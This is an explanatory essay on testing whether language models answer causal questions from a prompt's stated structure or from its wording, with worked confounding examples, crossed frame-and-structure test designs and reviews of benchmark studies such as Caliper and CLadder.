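# Prompt-prior reliance and stable causal abstraction in language models: what behavioural tests can distinguish

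## Two accounts of how a model answers a causal question

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A user types a request, called the prompt, and the model writes a reply. Many prompts are about cause and effect, such as whether a drug would help, why a pump failed, or what a higher price would do to sales. Models often answer these questions correctly, and since about 2022 researchers have disagreed about what a correct answer is evidence of. The model may have worked from the causal relations that the prompt describes. Or it may have written the reply that usually follows similar wording, in which case it would have written the same reply even if the prompt had described quite different relations.

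A prompt might state that air grows colder with height, then ask whether a thermometer carried from a valley to a summit will show a lower reading. A model could correctly answer yes by applying the stated relation to the thermometer. It could also answer yes without using that statement, because texts about mountains often mention cold air. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses altitude and temperature to make a related point about learning. One can find the relation by taking measurements in many places or by reading an encyclopaedia article, and the resulting answer is the same, although someone who learns only from texts also picks up their mistakes.

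The *causal structure* of a prompt is which variables affect which, and how strongly, as the prompt specifies. The *frame* is everything in the prompt that can change while the causal problem stays the same: names, cover story, tone, sentence order, and the role given to the model ("you are a doctor"). *Prompt-prior reliance* means basing the answer on what the frame makes likely, regardless of the causal structure. (In statistics, a prior is what one expects before looking at the evidence.) *Stable causal abstraction* means mapping differently worded prompts to the same causal model and computing the answer from that model.

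Both accounts are claims about what an answer depends on, and neither settles whether a model understands causation in some deeper sense. Relying on the frame can be reasonable in ordinary use, because most medicines that people ask about do help somebody, so the frame carries real information. It becomes a fault when a prompt gives its own numbers and asks what follows from them. The two accounts also don't cover every case. A model can read the structure correctly and then make an arithmetic error, or it can compute the answer to some problems and guess from the wording on others.

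### Structural causal models and three kinds of question

Researchers usually represent a causal structure as a *structural causal model*, a tool developed mainly by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has a set of variables and an equation for each, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and some unexplained influence. It also assigns probabilities to the unexplained influences. The rule for interventions makes the equations causal. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), setting X to a value means replacing the equation for X with that value and leaving every other equation unchanged. The usual causes of X then stop affecting it, but the variables that X affects still respond.

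An *observational* question about such a model asks what is likely given that X occurs, with nobody interfering. An *interventional* question asks what would follow if someone made X occur. Zečević and colleagues illustrate the difference with a published correlation (r = 0.791) between countries' chocolate consumption per head and their number of Nobel laureates per head. Learning that a country eats a lot of chocolate is a reason to expect more laureates there. But if national wealth drives both, as they suppose, shipping chocolate to the country would not produce more laureates. A *counterfactual* question asks how a case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in their survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, phrase the interventional question as "What if I do" and the counterfactual one as "What if I had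 done".

### A worked example

The following problem is small enough to check by hand, and in it observation and intervention point in opposite directions. There are three variables, each either 1 or 0. Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. Z is 1 in half of all cases. X is 1 in 80% of the cases where Z = 1 and in 20% of the cases where Z = 0. The probability that Y = 1 depends on both of the others:

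| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Z = 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Let Z be severe illness, X taking a medicine and Y recovery. The medicine raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both severe and mild cases.

If everyone took the medicine, half of the patients would still be severe cases and half mild, because treatment does not change how ill people were beforehand. The recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. Making X happen therefore raises the probability of Y from 0.55 to 0.65.

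Now suppose we only observe who takes the medicine and who recovers. Severely ill patients take it far more often, so they make up 80% of takers, and the recovery rate among takers is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. Among non-takers, only 20% are severely ill, and the recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. Takers recover less often than non-takers, even though the medicine helps both severely ill and less ill patients. Severity (Z) is a confounder, a common cause that makes taking the medicine (X) and recovery (Y) correlate (here, negatively) for reasons other than the effect of X on Y.

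These numbers are not enough to answer the counterfactual question. Suppose a severely ill patient took the medicine and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? One possible equation for Y gives each patient a single random number between 0 and 1, and she recovers if it is below her probability of recovery in the table. Her number was then below 0.4, and she would have recovered without the medicine only if it was also below 0.3, so the chance is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Another possible equation uses two independent random numbers, one for the outcome with the medicine and one for the outcome without it. Her recovery then gives no information about the second number, so the chance is 0.3. Both equations reproduce the table exactly. Zečević and colleagues make the general point that interventional questions can be answered with knowledge of the causal graph, whereas counterfactual ones require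 the equations. An interventional question is therefore the safer choice for a test item that should have one right answer and gives only probabilities in the prompt.

Nothing in the arithmetic depends on medicine. The same numbers fit other cover stories:

| Frame | Z = 1 | X = 1 | Y = 1 | What the wording leads one to expect of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | the illness is severe | the patient takes the medicine | the patient recovers | raises Y |
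| Exposure | the worker is in the older factory hall | the worker breathes solvent fumes | the worker's lungs are clear at the end of the year | lowers Y |
| Invented words | the brell is morvic | the brell telds | the brell quars | nothing in particular |

In all three versions, making X happen raises Y from 0.55 to 0.65. Solvent fumes do not really clear the lungs, but the prompt stipulates that in this factory they do and asks what follows. A model that relies on the frame will say "raises" for the medicine and "lowers" for the fumes, while a model that computes from the structure will say "raises" every time. A right answer about the medicine is therefore weak evidence for either account, since both predict it. A right answer about the fumes is harder to get from the wording, as is a right answer in a reversed version of the example where the medicine does harm.

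With these numbers, a model could also make an error that fits neither account. If it reads the structure but mistakes the interventional question for the observational one, it will compare 0.50 with 0.70 and say "lowers" in every frame. A "lowers" answer to the fumes version could therefore come from the frame or from this confusion, but the same answer to the medicine version is very unlikely to come from the frame.

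### What "abstraction" means

"Abstraction" has a technical sense, which came out of work on a different problem, that of when a simple causal description is faithful to a detailed one. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with an election. The detailed model has 99 voters, two advertisements that may or may not run, and a total vote. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements alike. The simple model keeps only the advertisements, the total for each group and the winner. A map sends every state of the detailed model to a state of the simple one. Many detailed states can map to the same simple state, since a group total of 20 stands for every way in which 20 of the 33 could have voted in favour. States can be merged like this only if the differences between them don't change the effects. If two ways of arriving at the same total led to different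 outcomes, the total would not be a valid variable.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, reduce the condition to a single equation. With its symbols partly spelled out, it reads:

τ(result of intervention *i* in the detailed model) = result of intervention ω(*i*) in the simple model

Here τ is the many-to-one map from states of the detailed model to states of the simple one, and ω translates each intervention on the detailed model into its counterpart on the simple one. Intervening on the detailed model and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ first and then making the intervention given by ω.

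The detailed model can be a neural network, such as a language model. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that adds three numbers, and ask whether it adds two of them first and then adds the third. If it does, the internal states it forms for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should have the same effect on the rest of the computation, because both represent five. And if an experimenter replaces the state for 1 + 2 with the state for 4 + 5 while the network is computing 1 + 2 + 3, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This experiment requires access to the network's internal states.

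The term applies more loosely when only prompts and answers are available. The language model should now merge prompts, mapping the three frames above and every other wording of the same problem to one causal model, from which 0.55 and 0.65 follow. An edit to the structure specified in the prompt replaces the intervention, and the answer has to change when the edited structure requires it.

A definition of causal abstraction has to cover the edits as well as the merging. Beckers and Halpern show that, under the looser definition they start from, two causal models with nothing in common can each count as a transformation of the other if we consider only one background situation and no interventions. The behavioural equivalent would be a program that replies "raises" to every prompt, so that its answers are perfectly stable across frames even though it has abstracted nothing.

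### How the dispute began

*Investigating Causal Understanding in LLMs* (Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler, 2022) was an early attempt to separate the two accounts by experiment. It tested whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered from the form of a prompt or from its content. Some items gave the model a pair of everyday sentences ("My car got dirty. I washed the car.") and it had to say which caused the other. Others described one coloured ball hitting a second, which hit a third, and the model had to say which ball started the chain. A further set replaced the balls with nonsense words, so that knowledge about balls could not help.

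In a longer account of the project, Hobbhahn and Lieberum report that swapping the order of the sentences had a large effect when the prompt contained no solved examples. With one or five solved examples, the effect was small as long as the examples and the question used the same order. When the orders differed, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, which they describe as the model being "baited" by the pattern of the examples. In some conditions, five examples lowered accuracy more than one did.

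They ran no statistical tests and asked readers to take the findings as intuitive judgments. Swapping the sentences may also change their meaning, because English speakers usually tell events in the order they happened. "The red ball hit the green ball. The blue ball hit the red ball." may describe a different sequence of collisions, one that the red ball did start. Part of the effect of swapping could therefore be a response to content. The same could be true of the drop after mismatched examples, though this makes it harder to explain why extra examples sometimes hurt.

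Results were more favourable in 2023, when Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT models did well on counterfactual questions and beat earlier methods. Zhao and colleagues add that the benchmark is simple, since an item typically gives one premise and asks what would have happened if it had been false. Zečević and colleagues raised a different objection to a similar success, high accuracy on the Tübingen cause–effect pairs. The dataset contains measurements for 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. The language models received only the variables' names, which are enough to answer correctly when the pair is familiar.

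Zečević and colleagues start from a theorem about Pearl's hierarchy of questions: without causal assumptions, observational data cannot determine the answers to interventional questions. Training text is an unusual kind of observational data because it contains sentences that state causal facts. A program that learns which statements tend to go with which questions can therefore answer interventional questions correctly without any model of the mechanism. They conjecture that this happens whenever a language model gets a causal question right, and they call such models "causal parrots".

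They say that proving the conjecture would require identifying the source of the causal facts in the training data and showing that reciting those facts is the best strategy for reducing training error. They judged both close to infeasible and tested only whether models give the right facts as answers. The conjecture therefore remains unproven, and the paper's flat statement that language models "cannot be causal" goes beyond what its experiments could establish.

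One of those experiments bears directly on frames. It consists of 15 questions about short causal chains, some with real-world terms (rising temperatures, melting poles, rising sea level, with "people walking faster" substituted for one of them), some with invented words such as "Quab", and some with a mixture. GPT-3 got 5 right. GPT-4 got 13, including every question made up entirely of invented words. Both of its errors were on questions containing real-world terms. With a few worked examples in the prompt it got all 15, and Zečević and colleagues say it did so by using only the information provided. Two errors are far too few to support a conclusion, but they are the kind we would expect from prompt-prior reliance. The perfect score on invented words is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the parrot account, because there was nothing about those words to recite.

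People often confuse the parrot account, which is about where a model's causal knowledge comes from, with prompt-prior reliance, which is about what a model does when a prompt supplies its own causal structure. A model might have learned everything it knows about medicines by rote and still compute 0.65 and 0.55 correctly from the numbers in the prompt.

Many available tests could not detect the difference. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) collected 39 data sets and tasks and found that a significant proportion were in effect tests of causal parrots. CLadder, released by Jin and colleagues in 2023, allows a sharper comparison. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets*, by Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, uses it to evaluate more recent models and describes questions on all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy: associational (observational), interventional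 and counterfactual. The causal structures come in commonsensical, anti-commonsensical and nonsensical versions, which correspond to the medicine, the fumes and the brells. On the anti-commonsensical items, a model that recites what is usually true should give different answers from one that works from the structure in the prompt.

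## Predictions on which the two accounts differ

An answer favours one account over the other only if the two accounts predicted different answers. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes prompt engineering, which searches for the best-scoring wording, from prompting studies, which vary prompts systematically to test a falsifiable claim. The medicine question cannot distinguish the two accounts. On the fumes question, the frame leads to the same wrong answer as confusing intervention with observation, so separating these two explanations requires a second version of the problem, in which X lowers Y.

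### The reversed example

To build it, swap the two values of P(Y = 1) within each value of Z and leave everything else alone:

| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Z = 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If everyone took the medicine, 55% of patients would recover (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55). If nobody took it, 65% would recover (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65). Making X happen now lowers the probability of Y by ten percentage points, whereas before it raised that probability by ten.

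The observed association stays negative. Severely ill patients still make up 80% of takers, so takers recover at a rate of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40, and non-takers at 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80. In the original version the two rates were 0.50 and 0.70. The prompts for the two versions can be identical apart from the placement of four numbers, so any systematic difference in a model's answers must come from that change.

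### Crossing structure and frame

Each version can appear in the medicine frame, which suggests that X helps, or in the fumes frame, which suggests that it harms. That makes four items, all asking whether making X happen raises the probability of Y. Three strategies answer them as follows:

| Structure | Frame | Type of item | Computing from the structure (correct) | Following the frame | Reading off the observed association |
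|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (X raises Y) | Medicine | Congruent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original (X raises Y) | Fumes | Conflict | Yes | No | No |
| Reversed (X lowers Y) | Medicine | Conflict | No | Yes | No |
| Reversed (X lowers Y) | Fumes | Congruent | No | No | No |

The frame and the causal structure suggest the same answer on a *congruent item* and opposite answers on a *conflict item*. The column for following the frame depends on an assumption about what each cover story leads a model to expect. Researchers should measure that expectation rather than guess it.

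No single row identifies the strategy. A "no" to the original fumes item fits both the frame and the association, and a "no" to the reversed medicine item fits both the association and the correct calculation. Each strategy produces a different pattern of answers across the four rows, but the rows cannot distinguish a model that relies on the association from one that always answers "no", because both would answer "no" four times.

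Changing who takes the medicine removes it. Let X be 1 in 20% of the cases where Z = 1 and in 80% of the cases where Z = 0, so that mildly ill patients are now the main takers. The observed rates for takers and non-takers become 0.80 and 0.40 in the original version, and 0.70 and 0.50 in the reversed one. The effects of intervening do not change. A model that uses the association will now answer "yes" to all four items, while models using the other strategies will answer as before.

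Stable causal abstraction predicts that a model's answer will stay the same when only the frame changes and will change when the causal structure is reversed. Prompt-prior reliance predicts that the answer will change with the frame but not when the structure is reversed.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested both halves on people and 46 language models, using everyday scenes. In one scene, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. In another, a painting replaces Chicago. Turning around moves neither, so anyone working from the geometry should find the two questions equally easy. People gave the correct direction 58% of the time for nearby objects and 64% for distant ones, a small gap with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. The model whose answers best matched people's, gemma-4-12b, also did worse on nearby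 objects.

In another pair of scenes, the correct answer changes with the soup's location. When Ali turns on the stove, soup on the stove gets warmer, but soup on the table gets colder. People and models did well on the first scene and often failed on the second, although the prompts differ by one word. This is weaker evidence than a failure on the reversed medicine item would be, because readers have to infer that soup on a table cools, and they may wonder how far the table is from the stove.

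### Why accuracy or invariance alone is not enough

With equal numbers of the four items, a model that follows the frame scores 50%, and so does a model that always says "no", so accuracy would be enough to detect both. But benchmarks built from everyday material will tend to have more congruent items than conflict items, since everyday causes mostly have the effects people expect. If 80% of the items are congruent, a model that follows the frame scores 80% without using the structure.

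Logic has a close parallel to the crossed design. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models whether syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) were valid, and varied separately whether the conclusion was true in the real world. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" counts as valid with a false conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, did as follows:

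| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98% |

The model was almost perfect on congruent items, where truth and validity agreed, and got about 64% right on the others. Its overall accuracy of 82% could therefore be mistaken for moderate skill at logic across the whole test. The same model would have scored about 92% on a test with 80% congruent items.

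Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when a model's answers change. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept the sentence pairs fixed and changed the instructions. When the instructions drew attention to contradictions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy barely changed, from 85.8% to 86.4%, but the share of contradictions it identified rose from 81% to 97%, and it recognised fewer of the pairs in the other two classes. Across four sets of instructions, 24% of the pairs received more than one label. Kim and colleagues used a small set of hand-written prompts and say that paraphrases would be needed to separate the effect of an instruction's meaning from that of its exact wording.

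Invariance has the opposite weakness. If a study only rewords its prompts, a model that always says "no" would get a perfect score, and so would a model that bases its answers on the association.

The same problem affects the *content effect*, the measure of bias that Bertolazzi and colleagues use. It averages how much more accurate the model is on valid arguments when the conclusion is true and how much more accurate it is on invalid arguments when the conclusion is false. If the cells are weighted equally, this equals accuracy on congruent items minus accuracy on conflict items. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348, and a model that judged by plausibility alone would score 1. A model that calls every argument invalid scores 0, the same as one that judges every argument correctly.

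One remedy is to report both quantities, and another is to combine them. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a shared competition on syllogisms, the organisers scored each system by

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

so that bias reduces the credit for accuracy. Their content effect also includes the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, which is as large as it can be for a model that always gives the same answer. A single score is convenient for ranking, but it can't tell a reader whether a low value came from bias or from poor logic. For that, the accuracies in the four cells are more useful.

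### A model that uses both

The strategies in the table are extremes, and real models probably fall between them. A simple formula covers the range:

logit P(yes) = b + w_s·s + w_f·f

Here s is +1 if the structure makes "yes" correct and −1 if it makes "no" correct, and f is +1 if the frame suggests "yes" and −1 if it suggests "no". The weights w_s and w_f measure how strongly the structure and the frame move the answer, and b is a general leaning towards "yes" or "no". The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which puts probabilities on a scale where these effects can be added. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%.

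Take b = 0, w_s = 1 and w_f = 2, so that the frame counts for twice as much as the structure. On a congruent item the two add up to 3 in favour of the right answer, and the model is right 95% of the time. On a conflict item they leave 1 − 2 = −1, and it is right 27% of the time. A benchmark with 80% congruent items would report 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 27%, or about 82%. Other weights give other profiles:

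| w_s | w_f | Congruent items | Conflict items | Benchmark with 80% congruent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 27% | 82% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% | 73% |
| 3 | 2 | 99% | 73% | 94% |
| 6 | 2 | over 99% | 98% | over 99% |

A model that uses only the structure but makes many mistakes can get the same benchmark score as a model that ignores the structure altogether, as the second and third rows show.

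In the last three rows, the frame has the same weight and contributes the same amount to the logit, but the accuracy gap between congruent and conflict items shrinks from 76 points to less than 2. This happens because the frame rarely changes the answer when the structure's contribution is large enough. A small accuracy gap on easy problems is therefore poor evidence that the frame has no influence. The gap may reappear on harder problems, where the structure contributes less.

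The formula also shows why researchers need both kinds of edit. With weights of 1 and 2, the model answers "yes" to the original medicine item 95% of the time. Changing only the frame, to fumes, lowers this to 27%. Reversing only the structure lowers it to 73%, so the model still usually answers that the medicine helps. A researcher who tried only the second edit would find that the model responds somewhat to the structure, but would miss how much more it responds to the frame.

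On this reading, Qwen2.5-32B gave more weight to validity than to plausibility in the syllogism experiment, since it answered more than half of each kind of conflict item correctly. Reliance on the frame is a matter of degree, and a model can show a large content effect even when structure influences its answers more. Estimating the weights requires fitting the formula to many items.

The formula assumes that structure and frame combine in the same way on every item, which may be false. Suppose a model follows the frame outright on 73% of problems and computes the rest correctly. It will get all congruent items and 27% of conflict items right, a result that is hard to distinguish from the first row of the table. Repeating each item can separate the two cases if the model's replies are sampled with some randomness. A model that blends the two influences will vary its answer to a given conflict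 item from run to run, whereas one that switches strategies between items will answer each item the same way every time.

### Other explanations for the same answers

Simple mistakes, such as misreading a number or multiplying incorrectly, correspond to a modest w_s and a w_f of zero in the formula. They should be about as common on congruent items as on conflict items.

Some frames are harder to read than others. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models 11 questions about an effect with two independent causes. They crossed three factors: whether the variables had real names or random ten-character strings, whether the prompt contained irrelevant text, and whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step. They fitted a small causal model to each language model's answers. Irrelevant text made the fit worse, especially when the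 variables were random strings, and step-by-step reasoning made it better. Random strings do little to favour one answer over another, so the worse fit looks more like difficulty reading the prompt than reliance on the frame. A frame that only makes reading harder lowers accuracy in both versions of the problem, whereas a frame that suggests an answer lowers accuracy in one version and raises it in the other.

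Consistent errors are also hard to attribute to noise. When Studdiford and Lupyan gave 70 people some questions a second time, the participants' accuracy on the two occasions was correlated at 0.60, and they justified their wrong answers. The same check is easy to run on a language model.

Alternatively, the model may be able to compute the answer but not do so in some contexts. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the inconsistent answers in their own results need not mean that abstract reasoning is missing, since people and models might have the ability and express it only some of the time. For example, a medical cover story might lead the model to write in the style of a health leaflet and never start the arithmetic. The crossed design cannot rule this out, because a model that doesn't use the ability will follow the frame and produce the same table of results as a model that lacks it.

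Changing how the test asks for the answer might distinguish the two accounts. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B. The large effect therefore appeared when the models answered directly, and claims about what they are able to do have to allow for that. The reduction doesn't show that the models could already judge validity properly without the extra steps, since written reasoning may make possible a calculation that they can't do when they answer directly.

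### When relying on the frame is reasonable

The remaining explanation is that the frame is evidence and the model uses it sensibly. An influential version of this explanation comes from research on *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

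Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this to the way training text hangs together. A document usually keeps to one underlying pattern, which they call a concept; a short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next words well, a model has to infer from the text so far which concept it is reading. It then does the same with a prompt:

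p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model averages over the concepts that might have produced the prompt, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the weight concentrates on the right concept as the number of examples grows. The main assumption is that each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the unusual transitions between unrelated examples. They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks learned from prompt examples generated from one of these concepts but failed to learn from examples of a new concept.

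On this view, the fumes item contains evidence for two competing concepts. The cover story resembles writing about workplace hazards, where solvents harm the lungs, and the table of probabilities resembles a textbook exercise, where the answer is calculated from the numbers. Stable causal abstraction would mean treating every version of the item as the exercise. This extends the theory well beyond what Xie and colleagues tested, but it shows how one process could lead a model to follow the frame on some prompts and calculate correctly on others.

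With only two possibilities to weigh, Bayes' rule takes the form that Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

This is a sum, like the formula for the mixed model, so the terms of the two can be matched. If the frame supplies the prior odds and the prompt's numbers supply the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable those numbers are if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no", then a frame weight of 2 corresponds to a prior probability of 88% that the medicine helps. A structure weight of 1 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. On the reversed medicine item, the numbers count against the medicine and lower the probability that it helps to 73%.

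A conclusion of 73% is a mistake on the reversed item. The item stipulates its probabilities, so the answer is certain and no prior short of certainty should affect it. The same 73% could be reasonable if the question were whether a familiar medicine works and the evidence were a small, badly run trial in which patients did slightly worse on it. A likelihood ratio of 2.7 might be about right for such a trial, and a sensible reader would still believe that the medicine probably helps.

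Answering a question also requires a prior when the prompt leaves something out. Dettki and colleagues deliberately gave no base rates or causal strengths, to see what people and models would assume. Their questions have no single correct numerical answer, and if real variable names had changed the answers, that would not by itself have been an error. Most of the models answered as if the stated causes were nearly sufficient for the effect, while people allowed more for unmentioned causes. Allowing for such causes may well be better outside a laboratory, but it has no role in a test that stipulates the probabilities.

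Language models probably do not weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that several small open models began with a bias towards heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction training largely ignored the figure and still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Just three example flips markedly improved their predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update broadly as they should and that their errors come mostly from their priors. But when a problem stipulates the coin's bias, the stated percentage should settle the prediction and three flips should hardly affect it, which is the reverse of what these models did.

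In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) reject the hypothesis that it is. If a Bayesian model sees the records of 50 patients and then generates more, its prediction for the next patient should not shift on average, because the generated records contain no new information. They found settings in which the predictions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted as the generated sequences grew longer. Those models are now old, and predicting patient records is a different task from solving causal word problems, but the additive formula is still safer as a description of how answers vary than as an account of what happens inside the model.

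How a prompt presents its claims matters too. *Knowledge conflicts* are cases where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, as in "The capital of France is London". *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models often kept to the memorised fact. In that work, the outcome depended partly on how prominent the subject was in the training data and how firmly the context expressed its claim. A reader may reasonably take a bare statement about London for a slip, and may react the same way to a bare statement that solvent fumes clear the lungs. The fumes item therefore has to make clear that its probabilities are stipulated.

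## Rewording a problem without changing its causal structure

To test whether a model's answer depends on the frame, a researcher has to change only the frame. A *structure-preserving change* alters the names, setting, order or tone of a problem but keeps the causal structure, the question and the right answer the same. Such changes are easy to get wrong because the wording of the cover story often contains part of the problem too.

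The safest method is to make a written record of the problem and write each version from that record, in the words of the chosen frame. For the medicine example, the record holds three variables, three arrows (Z to X, Z to Y and X to Y), seven probabilities, and the question of whether making X happen raises the probability of Y. Using search and replace on a finished prompt is quicker, but it treats a word the same way whether the word stands for a whole variable, part of one, or parts of two.

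### Five kinds of change

| Change | What it removes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming the variables | Associations with particular words, such as "medicine" and "recovers" | Two variables end up with one name, or one variable with two |
| New cover story | Whatever the old setting led one to expect | The new setting suggests causes that the record doesn't contain |
| Reordering | Cues from what comes first or last | The order of the sentences told the order of events |
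| Active to passive voice | Cues from naming the cause before the effect | The question seems to ask something slightly different |
| Irrelevant additions | The clue that every sentence is needed | The added fact is relevant after all |

The effect of renaming the elements of a problem depends on the new names. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. They used descriptive words, unrelated nouns, misleading words (a volume called "surfacearea") and random letters. Across 18 models, descriptive names barely changed accuracy, and the other three kinds lowered it by a few points. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports much larger differences on BlocksWorld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. QwQ-32B's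 accuracy on renamed versions ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the names. It did worst when the names made sense together in another domain, such as gardening or a court case. When the names were random strings, the model unexpectedly recognised the original puzzle and translated the strings back. A test should therefore use several sets of names and report the spread in accuracy.

A new cover story removes more of the original wording than renaming the variables does, but it also adds expectations. A story about factory fumes suggests protective masks, which might affect both what workers breathe and the state of their lungs, so the prompt has to say that no other causes are involved. The researcher should also show people the story without its numbers and ask what they would expect.

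The probabilities in the medicine problem can be listed in any order. Reordering a narrative can change its meaning because readers take the order of sentences for the order of events, as Hobbhahn and colleagues showed with coloured balls. Added details can also change the causal structure. "The clinic has 40 beds" is harmless, but "Patients who took the medicine were mostly over 70" introduces a possible second confounder, and the stated numbers might then no longer be enough to determine the answer.

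### Checking that the right answer survives

A *solver*, a short program that computes the answer from the record, should return 0.65 and 0.55 for every version of the medicine problem. This check catches errors in the record and the answer key, but not in the wording, because the solver never reads the prompt.

A *round trip* tests the wording. Someone who has not seen the original record reads the prompt and writes down its variables, arrows, probabilities and question. The researcher compares this new record with the original, ignoring the names, and runs the solver on the new one. If the reader cannot tell which variable the question is about, or has to guess at an arrow, the rewording has failed. A language model can read thousands of prompts this way, but it shouldn't be the model under test, which might misread a prompt the same way in both the check and the test.

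Independent human readers should also solve a sample of the items, with some people getting the original version and others the reworded one. If people do worse on the reworded version, a similar drop in a model's accuracy is weak evidence of how the model reasons. The sample has to be fairly large, because if readers check 50 items and find no fault, the true share of faulty items could still be as high as about 6%.

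In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) had a language model produce 5,673 altered versions of arithmetic problems. Her checks rejected 1,200 of them, about one in five, which gives an idea of how often automatic rewording fails. For most kinds of change, one check was whether the new text logically implied the old one. This is not sufficient for additions, because adding "three of the apples were rotten" to a shopping problem may change the answer even though the new text still implies everything in the original. A language model acting as judge also had to confirm that the added material was irrelevant.

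### Caliper: placeholder names on three benchmarks

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct test of renaming on causal questions. Yu and Zhou took 1,500 CLadder questions with commonsensical stories, 500 from each level of Pearl's hierarchy. CLadder lists the words that stand for each variable, so their software could replace those words with X1, X2 and so on, in order of appearance, and leave the numbers and causal wording unchanged. They also used 274 multiple-choice questions from CRASS about what would have happened otherwise, and 1,000 e-CARE items about everyday causes and effects. These two datasets have no underlying causal model, so the software replaced every noun.

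Yu and Zhou tested five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and nine with between 70 billion and about a trillion. The models had to answer immediately, in a single token (a word or piece of a word). Someone working only from the causal model would give the same answers before and after renaming, so Yu and Zhou attribute any fall in accuracy to the loss of the original words. The table below shows the five small models' results on CLadder. Its last column is not from the paper and assumes that guessing scores 50%.

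| Question type | Original | Renamed | Fall (points) | Original accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Interventional | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| of which: average effect of X on Y | 72.0% | 61.3% | 10.7 | 22.0 |
| of which: collider bias | 58.5% | 50.8% | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| of which: back-door adjustment | 53.1% | 48.3% | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 | 6.0 |

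Questions about the average effect are the same kind as the medicine question. Collider bias is a misleading association that appears when looking only at cases that share a common effect. Back-door adjustment corrects for a confounder. The collider figures are based on only 26 questions.

Accuracy fell most for the average effect, which Yu and Zhou point out is also the kind of causal claim a model could have memorised ("smoking causes cancer"). The change also varied by story. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points for vaccines, 16.7 for obesity and 12.1 for smoking, but rose by 8.8 points for stories about water and 5.5 for stories about nature. Yu and Zhou say the stories with the largest falls carry strong real-world expectations. But they ranked the stories by the size of the fall and did not measure the expectations separately, and the top five also include candles and penguins.

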